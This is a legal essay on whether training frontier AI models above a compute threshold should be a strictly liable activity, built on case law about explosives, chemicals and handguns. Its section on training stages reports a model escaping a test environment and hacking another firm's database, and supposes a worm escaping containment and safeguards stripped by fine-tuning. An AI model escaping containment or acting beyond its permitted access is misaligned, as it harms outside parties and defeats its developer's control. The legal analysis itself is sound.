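# Training a frontier AI model above a compute threshold as a strictly liable activity

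## Strict liability, training runs and compute thresholds

Under tort law, people who suffer harm can sue those who caused it, but defendants usually have to pay only if they were careless. American courts impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting, which means that defendants have to pay even if they took every precaution. Some lawyers and campaigners want to extend strict liability to training very large AI models, usually defined as those whose training took more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. A company that trained such a model would then owe compensation for the harm the model caused, however careful the company had been.

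An AI model may cause harm long after it is trained, which makes it hard to identify the dangerous activity. Suppose a company trains a model, and two years later a stranger uses it to shut down a city's water supply. The training hurt nobody at the time, and the later harm depended on the stranger's decision to attack. It is unclear whether the dangerous activity was training the model, releasing it, or using it in the attack.

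### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message is negligent and has to pay. If she was sober, attentive and within the speed limit, and the cyclist shot out from behind a parked truck, she owes nothing, even if the injuries are the same. The duty to take reasonable care applies to AI companies without any new statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a developer who carelessly builds, stores or releases a system may have to pay for any resulting physical harm or property damage.

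Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. If a farmer's cattle push through a sound fence and eat the neighbour's corn, the farmer must still pay for the corn. This rule appears in the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, which courts often follow but are not bound by. *Strict Liability*, a set of course materials from Lewis & Clark Law School, reprints it next to a similar rule for owners of wild animals.

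Under negligence law, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents she still causes, so the law gives her no reason to drive less. Under strict liability she must pay for every accident she causes, so she also has to consider whether each trip is worth making. Lawyers use "activity level" to mean whether, how often and on what scale someone does a risky thing, as distinct from how carefully they do it. For an AI company, this covers whether to train another model and how large to make it. The legal economist Shavell (2018) prefers strict liability as a way of controlling activity levels. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not share this preference where AI is concerned.

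The doctrine goes back to the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*. Mill owners had a reservoir built above forgotten mine shafts, and the water broke through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The owners had taken no part in the works and knew of no weakness, though their engineer and contractor had been careless. The House of Lords still held the owners liable, on the principle that someone who collects on his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes keeps it there at his own peril.

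Not all American judges were persuaded. In 1864 a steam boiler at a paper mill in Schuylerville, New York, exploded and flew through several of a neighbour's buildings. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a New York court refused to make anyone pay without proof of fault. Judge Earl accepted an earlier decision against a canal company whose blasting had thrown rocks onto a house, because that damage was the direct and necessary result of the blasting. He did not think the damage from the boiler was a direct and necessary result of running it. His distinction between damage that an activity does directly and damage that follows when something goes wrong makes it harder to class training with blasting.

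Under either kind of liability, the plaintiff must also prove proximate cause, meaning that the defendant's conduct is connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible. An intervening act, which is something another person does between that conduct and the harm, may break the connection. Courts today tend to find that it does when the defendant could not have foreseen the act.

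AI companies can easily foresee misuse, since many of them publicly warn of it, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect those warnings to count against the companies in court. They add that "foreseeability" is pliable, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay. Their discussion is mostly about negligent defendants. How much a stranger's crime matters under strict liability is a separate problem, and courts have faced it before, for instance when thieves set off stored explosives.

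### The two tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

An abnormally dangerous activity is one that the common law subjects to strict liability because care cannot make it safe enough. The older term is "ultrahazardous", which Illinois courts still use in their model jury instructions. Two versions of the Restatement define such activities differently, in ways that matter for AI.

Section 519 of the Second Restatement (1977) states the rule: a person who carries on such an activity is liable for the resulting harm to other people, their land or their belongings, "although he has exercised the utmost care to prevent the harm". Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies them to AI. In plainer words they are:

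- (a) how high the risk is of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings
- (b) how likely it is that any such harm would be serious
- (c) whether the risk remains even when people take reasonable care
- (d) how far the activity falls outside "common usage", meaning what people ordinarily do
- (e) how badly the activity suits its location
- (f) the extent to which the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community

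A court considers all six factors and gives each the weight the evidence deserves, as Rubin (2008), a Maryland appeal judge, explained in *Gallagher v. H.V. Pierhomes, LLC*. There is no formula for adding them up. In *Gallagher*, builders drove piles into the bed of Baltimore's Inner Harbor to support 58 townhouses. Cracks appeared in the walls of Michela Gallagher's house, which stood 325 feet from the site and dated from just before the War of 1812. A jury found that the pile driving had caused the cracks and awarded her $55,189.14. But the trial judge had kept for herself the question of whether pile driving is abnormally dangerous. She decided that it was not and threw out the verdict. The appeal court agreed, and Gallagher got nothing because she had dropped her negligence claim.

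Connecticut's highest court imposed strict liability for pile driving in 1961, and Minnesota's did the same in 1968, but a third state did not impose it for the same work. There is no reason to expect all fifty states to agree on whether training a frontier AI model should carry strict liability.

An earlier Maryland case that Rubin discusses, *Yommer v. McKenzie* (1969), depended on how the court described the activity. Petrol had leaked from a filling station's tank into a family's well. The court said that putting a large tank next to a well from which a family drinks is abnormally dangerous, not that running a filling station is. In 1994 Maryland's highest court declined to extend the ruling to every leaking tank. A lawyer suing an AI company would also have to choose how to describe the activity. "Training AI models" covers thousands of harmless projects, while "training a model that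 can plan an attack on a power grid, on machines with an internet connection" is much narrower and sounds much more dangerous.

In Maryland the most important factor is often (e), the fit between the activity and its surroundings. That factor is hard to apply to a computation, because the site of a data centre is a poor guide to where the harm will occur. Henson would drop factors (d) and (e) for AI. Her article argues for strict liability but does not treat training as the dangerous activity. Her main example is the use of a program that selects patients for extra medical care and favoured White patients over Black ones. An argument that using such a program is abnormally dangerous gives little support to the claim that training it was too.

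The Third Restatement uses fewer factors than the Second. Simmons (2009) describes the old test as "spongy and indeterminate" and reports that the drafters expressly disavowed factor (f), the activity's value to the community. A developer sued under the Second Restatement can plead the medical discoveries that its models make possible, but the Third's test does not consider them. Section 20 of the Third requires that the activity create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" that remains even when all actors take reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. Section 25 reduces the award in proportion to the victim's own carelessness, which could matter to a company that lost data after ignoring security updates.

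Lewis & Clark Law School gives students a problem about a farmer, Fred, who burns off the straw on his 50 acres. Even with every reasonable precaution, about one in ten such fires escapes, and those that do are likely to cause substantial damage next door. Wind spreads Fred's fire to his neighbour's land, but a negligence claim fails because he was careful. The risk that remained despite his precautions looks like the sort that section 20 describes. If most farmers in the district burn their straw, however, Fred can avoid strict liability by showing that the practice is in common usage.

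One difficulty is that nobody has a figure like Fred's ten per cent for a training run. Another is the phrase "all actors", which seems to include the person who uses the model. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is plainly not taking reasonable care, so a developer can argue that deliberate misuse does not count towards the risk that remains despite reasonable care. The argument would not help a developer whose model escaped and did damage while everyone involved was being careful.

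The requirement that an activity not be in common usage counts in favour of strict liability for now, because only a handful of firms train the largest models. Ramakrishnan expects the requirement to get harder to satisfy as more developers, in more countries, become able to build models with dangerous abilities. If he is right, training would stop meeting the requirement because more companies were doing it, even if it had become no safer. Shavell thinks that the requirement rests on a logical error and has perverse consequences, and that courts should not ask about common usage at all, but it remains part of the test.

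### From pretraining to release

A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model. Ramakrishnan gives a lawyer's account of the process. The developer first collects data, including much of the text on the internet and, increasingly, text generated by other models. It obtains computing power, often from a cloud company, and its engineers choose an architecture, the plan by which the model turns inputs into outputs. The weights start out more or less random.

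The next stage is pretraining. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction will be slightly better. After an enormous number of repetitions, the resulting model can only continue a text.

Later stages of training make the model useful and more dangerous. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and the program adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. The score may reflect human preferences, but since about 2025 developers have also relied heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Ramakrishnan credits this technique with most of the recent progress in those fields. A legal definition of training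 that stopped at pretraining would therefore leave out the stage at which a model gains much of the software skill that a hacker would want.

After training, the developer stores the weights, tests the model, often uses it internally, and may release it. It can release the model by letting customers query it on the developer's servers, publishing the weights for anyone to download, or giving different groups different degrees of access. These steps overlap, since a developer can test a model before training ends. The table shows where harm can reach people outside the company.

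| Step | Part of the training run? | How harm can reach an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Hardly at all through the model's own actions, since it only predicts text |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | The model acts on outside computers, if the developer has given it tools and a connection |
| Storing the weights | No | A thief or an employee copies the weights and misuses the model |
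| Testing | No | The model, or a program it has written, gets out of the test environment |
| Use inside the company | No | The model acts against the developer's wishes and reaches other networks |
| Release | No | Users misuse the model, someone strips out its safeguards, or it malfunctions |

The scenario in the testing row used to be hypothetical. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers asking a model to write a computer worm, which then escaped the company's containment and spread to millions of machines. In July 2026 an OpenAI model did escape from a test environment and hacked into another company's online database, which Ramakrishnan cites as the first known case of its kind. No customer or criminal intervened between the developer's test and the damage, so the defence of an intervening act would be much weaker there than in the water-supply example. But because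 the model was being tested, a statute that makes "training" the dangerous activity may not cover this case, the clearest so far, unless it specifies whether testing counts.

### What a compute threshold does in a liability rule

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal rule applies. An operation (FLOP, short for floating-point operation) is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which a data centre performing 10^20 operations a second would reach in about eleven and a half days. Which operations should count toward the total is open to dispute.

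A liability rule can use a compute threshold to define the activity, select the defendant, or select the model. A hypothetical case shows the difference. Alder, a large company, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Birch, a small company, downloads them, removes the safeguards with a little cheap fine-tuning, and sells access. One of Birch's customers uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

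A legislature might write that anyone who conducts a training run above 10^26 operations carries on an abnormally dangerous activity. The threshold then defines the activity, so Alder's dangerous act is the run, and the patient's family would have to trace the death back to it through the acts of both Birch and the customer. The same wording would apply if Alder had kept the weights secret and burglars had copied them, although Alder could then also point to the burglary as an intervening cause.

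Alternatively, the statute might make a developer that has trained above 10^26 operations strictly liable for harm that results from releasing its models. The compute threshold would then determine who can be liable, and the release would trigger liability. This rule still covers Alder, except in the burglary version, where Alder released nothing and the family would need some other claim. It doesn't cover Birch in either version, because Birch's own computation was tiny.

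A statute could also make anyone who sells access to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations strictly liable for the harm the model does. The threshold would then determine which models are covered, and selling access would determine who is liable. Birch would be liable even though it never used close to that much compute, while Alder would not be, because it gave the weights away.

Only the rule that defines the activity depends on the claim that training is itself dangerous. Under the other two, the size of the run identifies a company or a product, and liability attaches to something that happens later. Someone who doubts that training resembles blasting can still support either of them. Legislatures can choose any of the three, but courts acting without a statute have only the Restatement factors to apply, and those include no numerical threshold.

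### Whether any court has ruled

No court is known to have held that training an AI model of any size is an abnormally dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan, whose article covers events up to July 2026, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Most lawsuits so far concern chatbots and their users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first, a federal court in Florida let the claims go forward in 2025, and a settlement was reported in January 2026. Courts in such cases may decide whether a model is a "product", and if it is, the separate and partly strict rules for manufacturers would apply. These cases do not address whether training is an abnormally dangerous activity like blasting.

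In 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote that developing and releasing the most advanced systems "could conceivably qualify" as abnormally dangerous, because few firms do it and the risks might be unusually large. They were not optimistic that courts would agree, because judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and typically refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that are no longer in their control.

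## Stored explosives set off by thieves: Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund

In at least one state, an owner who still has possession of explosives must pay for the damage even when a criminal sets them off. At 2:47 a.m. on 7 December 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine in the suburbs north of Anchorage, Alaska. DuPont leased the magazine from the federal government, and Yukon Equipment ran it. The blast damaged houses and other buildings within two miles and some beyond that. An earthquake station about 30 miles away recorded it at 1.8 on the Richter scale.

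Four young men had caused the explosion. They had stolen explosives from the site a day or two earlier and apparently wanted to hide the theft, so they drove back, broke into the magazine, set a charge and fled. An insurance company and others sued DuPont and Yukon Equipment for property damage. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held both companies strictly liable without finding that either had been careless. It did not accept that the thieves' crime relieved them of liability.

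### Why the court did not weigh the six factors

The companies wanted the judges to apply the six factors of the Second Restatement, and they had a decent argument on location. The magazine stood on 1,870 acres of federal land set aside for storing explosives, and the nearest building with any other use was 3,820 feet away. The companies also pointed out that people in the area needed a supply of explosives.

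The court thought the defendants would probably lose on the factors anyway. The government had chosen the land when fewer people lived nearby, and the damage reached well past its boundary. The judges thought the activity's value to the community mattered mainly where the community depends on it economically, as a cement-making town does. An AI developer that wanted credit for its models' medical discoveries would need a broader reading of that factor.

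But the majority did not rest its decision on the factors. It thought that questions about how great a risk is, how hard it is to remove and whether the place is suitable "suggest a negligence standard" and so bring back much of the inquiry that strict liability is meant to avoid. It also thought more than a century of decisions had settled the matter for explosives. In the majority's view, a homesteader in remote Alaska deserved compensation as much as someone in a city, because either loss was a cost of the explosives business. Owners would still have a reason to choose remote sites, since they would have less damage to pay for. Justice Rabinowitz agreed with the result but would have reached it through the six factors.

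This part of the ruling does little to help someone suing an AI company. The majority accepted that courts may still need the six factors for "unique hazards", and courts don't have a century of decisions about trained models to rely on. A plaintiff would have to win on the factors, whether the lawsuit was about training a model or storing one.

### The older cases on dangerous things

The Alaska judges took their rule from the Second Circuit's *Exner v. Sherman Power Const. Co.* (1931). A company building a hydroelectric works at Bellows Falls, Vermont, stored dynamite in a hut by the river and warmed it there before blasting. In February 1928 the hut blew up and killed three workers. The explosion also threw Delia Exner out of bed in her house, 935 feet away, and badly damaged the house. The court held the company liable although nobody had proved negligence and a deputy fire marshal had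 approved the hut. It compared anyone who stores dynamite in such a place to an insurer.

A Vermont statute prohibited keeping more than 50 pounds of dynamite within 50 rods (825 feet) of another person's inhabited building. The company had broken it, because other people lived within that distance. But the Exners lived farther away, and the appeal court decided that the statute gave them no claim. They won under the common law, which had no fixed distance. Similarly, if a statute set a compute threshold and a model trained just below it did harm, the victims could not use the statute, but they could still try the common law unless the legislature had ruled that out.

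Judge Augustus Hand conceded that blasting is more likely than storage to do damage, but he saw no reason to treat storage more leniently. He quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought that the possibility of a great danger should count as much as the probability of a smaller one. Holmes put the loss on "the person who introduces the peril into the community". His reasoning helps a plaintiff who can show that a catastrophe would be very bad but not that it was likely. With AI, it is less clear who introduces the peril, since the public may not be exposed to it until someone uses, steals or releases the model.

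*Exner* traces back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, a House of Lords case about a flooded mine, and its rule on things likely to do mischief if they escape. The Lords took this rule from Mr Justice Blackburn in the court below, who applied it even to things that are harmless while they stay where they are. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, roughly those that introduce something not naturally there.

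Blackburn said a defendant could be excused if the escape was the victim's own fault or, perhaps, if it resulted from an act of God or some other overwhelming force. He did not say whether the defendant would be liable if a vandal had broken the reservoir open, because that had not happened. The rule may matter less in England than its fame suggests. An Oxford University Press teaching podcast notes that some people think it has little practical significance today, because negligence, nuisance and statutes now cover so many of the same cases.

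### Whether a crime ends the owner's liability

Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the resulting harm even if someone else's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct unexpectedly causes it. vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) also includes harm caused by animals and forces of nature. For example, the owner of stored dynamite is still liable if a careless welder next door sets fire to it.

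In a caveat to section 522 of the Restatement, the Institute "expresses no opinion" on whether an act that is both deliberate and "intended to bring about the harm" ends the liability. The Restatement therefore does not resolve the case people worry about most with AI, in which someone uses a model to attack a hospital or a water supply.

The Third Restatement has no such gap. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct tortious. Section 34 applies the same limit when another person's independent act also contributes to the harm. If storing dynamite is considered abnormally dangerous partly because thieves may set it off, the liability covers an explosion they cause, but not harm from a crime unrelated to that danger.

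The Alaska court reached much the same position without citing section 522. It borrowed a test from negligence law, under which an intervening act is a "superseding cause" and ends liability if, in hindsight, it seems "highly extraordinary" that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. People had broken into the companies' magazines at least six times before, mostly to steal explosives, and the companies knew it. The court did not find it extraordinary that thieves would burn or blow up a place to hide what they had taken. It also noted that the danger of storing explosives was an explosion at the site, which was what had happened. It did not matter that the companies couldn't have predicted the details. The court concluded that the companies should bear the loss rather than their neighbours, because the companies had created the risk for their own benefit.

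In *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (1991), a fireworks shell went astray and exploded near spectators. Under the Supreme Court of Washington's rule, as given in the case brief *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (2014), another person's act ends strict liability only if it was unforeseeable in relation to the activity's extraordinary risk. But the act in question was a manufacturer's possible carelessness, so the case is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a deliberate crime.

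Other courts have been more lenient toward the owners of explosives. Sixteen days before the Alaska decision, the Missouri Court of Appeals decided *Pecan Shoppe, Etc. v. Tri-State Motor Transit Co* (1978). A striking employee had stood on a motorway bridge and fired three rifle shots at his employer's dynamite truck. The explosion killed the driver and damaged a restaurant and service station. The restaurant's owner lost the case even though the crime was hardly a surprise, since there had been 33 violent incidents in the previous two weeks, including seven shootings at the company's vehicles.

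Missouri imposed strict liability for storing explosives, but most states did not impose it on carriers, and the court followed the majority. It also refused to extend strict liability to an explosion caused by a third person's crime. Because the court gave both reasons, it's hard to tell how it would have treated an owner whose warehouse had been the target.

An older California case, *Kleebauer v. Western Fuse & Explosives Co* (1903), also involved stored explosives that someone set off deliberately. In 1898 an employee at a fuse factory near Oakland killed a vegetable seller, barricaded himself in the powder magazine and threatened to set it alight if anyone tried to arrest him. The sheriff's men waited overnight, then tried to arrest him, and he blew it up. The explosion killed several deputies and did $400 of damage to the house of Frederick and Lisetta Kleebauer. A jury found for the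 Kleebauers, but the California Supreme Court reversed. The company had been careful, and the judges thought it should not have to insure its neighbours against something entirely beyond its control.

### Weights in place of dynamite

Suppose burglars copy a model's weights from the developer's own servers and use them to attack a hospital. In some ways the weights resemble the dynamite in the magazine, since they do nothing in storage but a thief may want them for what they can do. They also fit Blackburn's wording fairly well, as something a company collects for its own purposes and knows will do mischief if it gets out. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the storage of explosives in populated areas as an example of strict liability. For weights, however, they suggest a milder rule, a duty under negligence law to secure the weights of sufficiently high-risk models against theft.

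Unlike stolen dynamite, stolen model weights are not missing from where they were stored, because the thief takes a copy. The developer may therefore not learn of the theft, and recovering one copy does nothing about any others.

The burglars in the Alaska case wanted to destroy evidence, and nothing in the opinion suggests that they wanted to damage anyone's house. Because they did not intend the harm that the neighbours suffered, their crime was arguably not the kind that the caveat to section 522 leaves open. A court could follow the Alaska decision on the burglars and still decide differently about someone who steals a model to attack a hospital, because that person intends to harm the victims.

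Distance is a bigger problem. In February 1975, a dynamite explosion at Charles Bridges' home in Indiana killed his twelve-year-old son and injured Bridges and another son. About three weeks earlier, Kentucky Stone had reported the theft of about forty sticks of dynamite from its plant roughly a hundred miles away. A government chemist found that residue from the house had a similar composition to the company's explosives. Bridges sued the company for storing the dynamite negligently.

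The Supreme Court of Indiana, in *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc.* (1981), assumed that the company had been negligent and still ruled in its favour. It held that the theft, the journey, the preparation of the explosives and the trespass at the house were together a superseding cause. The court contrasted this with Anchorage, where the damage was immediate and around the storage site. It also rejected Alaska's blanket rule for stored explosives in favour of applying the six factors case by case.

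A theft of weights looks much more like the Indiana case than the Alaskan one. The harm would probably come weeks or months later, possibly on another continent. It is hard to see why a careful developer should have to pay when a company that may have been careless with its dynamite did not. Still, the Indiana court expressly limited its decision to the facts of the case, and the company had reported the theft promptly, which a developer could not do if it never noticed the theft.

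Justice DeBruler dissented, comparing the case with an earlier one in which the same court had let a jury decide whether unlawfully supplying alcohol was a proximate cause of harm from drunk driving. He thought stolen dynamite was even more likely to endanger people. His argument also applies to stolen model weights, but less well, because a thief might only want to save the cost of training a competing product.

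There is also a good reply to the point about distance. Dynamite mainly endangers people near it, whereas model weights are dangerous because someone can use them against victims anywhere. If a court accepted that holding the weights was abnormally dangerous for this reason, strict liability would cover a distant attack under sections 29 and 34 of the Third Restatement. The developer has a stronger argument that deliberate misuse does not count towards the risk that remains despite reasonable care. If that argument succeeded, strict liability would not apply.

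Strict liability would also affect AI developers' behaviour differently. The Alaska judges expected it to lead companies to store explosives away from houses, but moving a data centre to the desert would not protect anyone from stolen weights. A developer could instead improve its security, keep fewer copies of the weights or delete a model it did not need.

Developers also usually build models for people to use. DuPont and Yukon Equipment had no dealings with the men who broke in, whereas the people most likely to misuse an AI company's model include its own customers. If the company runs the model on its own servers and sells access, it keeps the weights and can cut a customer off, but it gave that customer access and its own computers carry out the harmful request. Such a company may be more like a blasting firm that fires charges wherever its clients ask than like the owner of a burgled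 magazine. A company that publishes its weights no longer controls who has them, so it can invoke the courts' usual refusal to hold makers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control.

### Keeping a dangerous thing and making one

These cases are difficult to use against training for a more basic reason. The companies in Anchorage and Bellows Falls were liable because they kept explosives, whereas training makes the dangerous thing. The developer also keeps what it makes, but that is a separate activity. The Alaska court did not ask who had made the explosives in the magazine, because the answer would not have affected its decision.

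DuPont's cases show why the difference matters. In Alaska, it was strictly liable because it stored the explosives. In a 1953 West Virginia case, which the Missouri judges discussed, DuPont had made and shipped dynamite that a trucking firm was carrying on a public road. The court there rejected absolute liability, the older name for strict liability, in a suit against both companies.

Courts have sometimes held makers of explosives strictly liable, however. The Second Circuit relied on an 1899 Ohio case in which a company that manufactured and stored nitroglycerine was liable for an explosion without proof of negligence. A comment in the first Restatement, which the Alaska court quoted, lists the manufacture of high explosives with their storage, transport and use as activities that few people carry on. Even the California court that ruled for the fuse company noted that its plant did not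 make explosives, which suggests that making them might have counted against the company. But a powder mill endangers its neighbours largely because it may blow up while it is running. The comparable danger in a training run would be harm that the model does before the run ends, not an attack that a stranger carries out using the model two years later.

*Rylands* gives some support to liability for training. Blackburn's rule covers a person who "brings" the dangerous thing onto his land and keeps it there, and he observed that no mischief could have happened if it had not been brought there. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat "creating" powerful AI systems that nobody understands as abnormally dangerous. But he compares it to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, which involve using or keeping a dangerous thing rather than making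 one. The owners in *Rylands* also had to pay because the water escaped, and would have owed no damages for building the reservoir if it had held.

So the explosives cases support strict liability for holding the weights better than they support it for training them. The two rules would often apply to the same company, since a developer normally holds the weights it has trained. They would also overlap in time, because developers save copies of the weights during a run, and a burglar could steal one. But if a developer gave a copy to a business partner and thieves stole it from the partner, a rule about holding would apply to the partner, while a rule about training would apply to the developer.

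Strict liability for holding model weights makes little sense when the weights are published. Thousands of people may have downloaded the same file, and a thief has no reason to break into their computers for something he can get for free.

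## Makers of chemicals, guns and fertiliser

American courts have usually refused to treat making a dangerous product as an abnormally dangerous activity when the product caused harm only after passing to someone else. These decisions are the biggest legal obstacle to strict liability for training. Posner (1990) gives the fullest reasoning in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, which concerned a leaking railway tank car. Lawyers often treat it as the leading case on abnormally dangerous activities.

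### The leaking tank car

In January 1979 American Cyanamid, a large chemical company, filled a leased tank car at its Louisiana plant with 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, bound for another of its plants in New Jersey. Acrylonitrile, which is used to make plastics and acrylic fibres, is highly toxic and catches fire easily. A week later, when the car was in a switching yard just south of Chicago, workers saw liquid gushing from an outlet with a broken lid. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes for a few hours. Roughly a quarter of the load had escaped. The small railway that ran the yard spent $981,022.75 on the cleanup, which the state had ordered it to carry out.

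The railway sued Cyanamid and at first won. In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, Moran (1987) held the company strictly liable for sending acrylonitrile through a residential area. According to ELR's published summary of the ruling, *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), he thought the chemical so dangerous that the risk of serious harm was great even if a spill was unlikely. But the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Illinois, reversed the decision in an opinion by Judge Posner.

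Posner started from factor (c) of the Second Restatement, which concerns whether reasonable care can remove the risk. He illustrated a risk that care can't remove with *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down by accident in a New York garden and a crowd trampled the vegetables while trying to rescue him. The balloonist had not been careless, since nobody at the time could land a balloon at a chosen spot, but he still had to pay. More care would not have helped, but flying less often or somewhere emptier would have. In Posner's account, strict liability exists to make people consider such changes. The case also gives plaintiffs a small argument about intervening acts, because the crowd did the damage, though it meant well.

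Care, by contrast, would have prevented the leak from the tank car. Acrylonitrile is not corrosive enough to eat through a properly maintained valve, so somebody must have been careless, whether Cyanamid, one of the railways or the firm that leased out the car. Posner thought the threat of a negligence suit gave companies enough reason to take care. The court sent the case back so that the railway that had sued could pursue its negligence claim.

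An AI developer could use this reasoning whenever an ordinary mistake, such as failing to isolate a test machine properly, led to harm. The defence would be awkward because the developer would more or less concede that someone, quite possibly itself, had been negligent.

Trade associations told the court that strict liability would have "devastating" effects on chemical companies. Posner thought they were exaggerating the danger, because if care prevents nearly all spills, strict liability adds only the cost of the few that remain. AI companies would face the same reply if they claimed both that careful developers cause almost no harm and that strict liability would ruin them.

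### Activities, not substances

The railway's lawyer had stressed how toxic and flammable acrylonitrile was. Posner thought this irrelevant, because in law abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". Natural gas is also flammable and poisonous, yet running a gas well is not an ultrahazardous activity. The relevant activity was moving acrylonitrile by rail through a populated area, and Cyanamid was sued mainly as the manufacturer that had shipped it.

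The opinion, which Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reprints in full, then states that a manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous when someone handles or uses it after it has left the premises, "even if the danger is foreseeable". This rule is the biggest obstacle to strict liability for training. Under it, proof that a developer knew its model could help an attacker would not be enough to make training the dangerous activity.

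Posner's reasoning depended largely on control. He accepted that several courts had imposed strict liability for storing dangerous chemicals, but said that a company has more control over a chemical it stores than over one it ships. He doubted that manufacturers would study railways to pick the safest route, and noted that a safer route might not exist, since the big rail hubs are in cities.

He also worried about where such liability would stop. A table in the court's record ranked the 125 hazardous materials that American railways carried in the largest volumes, and acrylonitrile came 53rd. The railway's lawyer conceded that her argument would also cover the 52 materials ranked above it, including petrol, and quite possibly the 72 below. A judge considering strict liability for training would have a similar worry, because many models can give a criminal some help. A statute with a compute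 threshold would at least set a limit that a court would otherwise have to invent.

Posner left manufacturers' liability open in one situation. If Cyanamid could feasibly have made a safer chemical that did the same job, he wrote, there would have been an argument for holding manufacturers strictly liable for accidents during shipment. He declined to say how strong that argument was, and the railway had not suggested that Cyanamid could make such a chemical. AI developers have options that Cyanamid apparently lacked, such as training a smaller model or leaving material on dangerous viruses out of the training data. If a less dangerous model would serve most customers nearly as well, strict liability might push developers towards it. This passage supports strict liability for training more than any other in the opinion, but Posner was commenting on an argument nobody had made, and he was discussing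 accidents, not crimes.

A plaintiff could also point out that the rule about products that have left the manufacturer's hands does not fit the many AI models that developers run on their own servers and sell access to. But the dangerous activity would then be running the models for customers, and the plaintiff would still have no reason to single out training.

Other courts don't have to follow *Indiana Harbor Belt*. It was a federal court's prediction of what the Supreme Court of Illinois would decide, and Illinois judges could disagree. But judges elsewhere have found it persuasive. In 2019, a federal court in Missouri quoted Posner's line about substances and activities in litigation over the weedkiller dicamba.

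### Handguns

Gun makers had already won on similar grounds. In July 1982 an inmate escaping from an Oregon jail shot Irving Burkett in the head, permanently injuring him, with a .22 handgun small enough to hide as a belt-buckle decoration. A federal judge dismissed Burkett's claims for negligence and for a defective product, so his lawyers argued that designing, making and marketing such a gun was abnormally dangerous. The judge asked the Oregon Supreme Court whether state law allowed this claim, and *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc* (Jones, 1985) held that it did not.

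Oregon courts ask whether an activity threatens harm of exceptional size or likelihood despite the utmost care, rather than relying on the six factors. They had imposed strict liability for blasting, storing natural gas, spraying herbicide from aircraft and burning fields. Each of these activities can hurt neighbours while it is going on, whereas making a gun looks dangerous only in light of what a buyer may do with it. Jones wrote that Oregon's rule might arguably have covered a claim about using the gun, but did not cover a claim about making it.

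He also rejected enterprise liability, the idea that a business should pay for the losses its products cause simply because they are hazards of that business. The Alaska judges in the case of the burgled explosives magazine had found this idea much more attractive. A court that agreed with them might be willing to apply strict liability to the training, but Oregon's court would need another reason to do so.

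The plaintiffs in *Burkett*, however, had not claimed that making and selling guns was dangerous apart from what people did with them, and Jones relied on that. Someone suing an AI developer could make such a claim about a training run in which the model had access to outside computers. The court also did not decide whether a criminal's act would have ended the manufacturer's liability, because it had already found the manufacturer not liable.

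Jones quoted a footnote by Judge John Minor Wisdom, who had rejected the same argument in a federal appeal from Louisiana. Wisdom thought that section 519 of the Second Restatement covers activities that are dangerous in themselves and can directly harm people "in the vicinity", such as storing dynamite in a city. Marketing a handgun did not qualify because any injury resulted from what a third party did afterwards. An AI developer would quote the footnote too, and the word "vicinity" would help its case, since the people whom a model harms may live nowhere near the data centre.

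In Maryland the gun maker lost, but on a new theory that the court created for the case. Olen Kelley sued after an armed robber shot him in the chest at the grocery store where he worked. The gun was a cheap revolver designed by Rohm, a West German company. Eldridge (1985), in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc*, wrote for the state's highest court that selling handguns was not an abnormally dangerous activity in Maryland, regardless of how the six factors might apply. The court had always confined that doctrine to people who own or occupy land, because an activity had to be abnormally dangerous in relation to the place where it happened, and the danger of a robber with a gun does not depend on the use of land.

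A claim about training would face the same problem in Maryland, because the harm from a stranger's misuse of the model is no more connected to the developer's data centre than Kelley's wound was to the factory.

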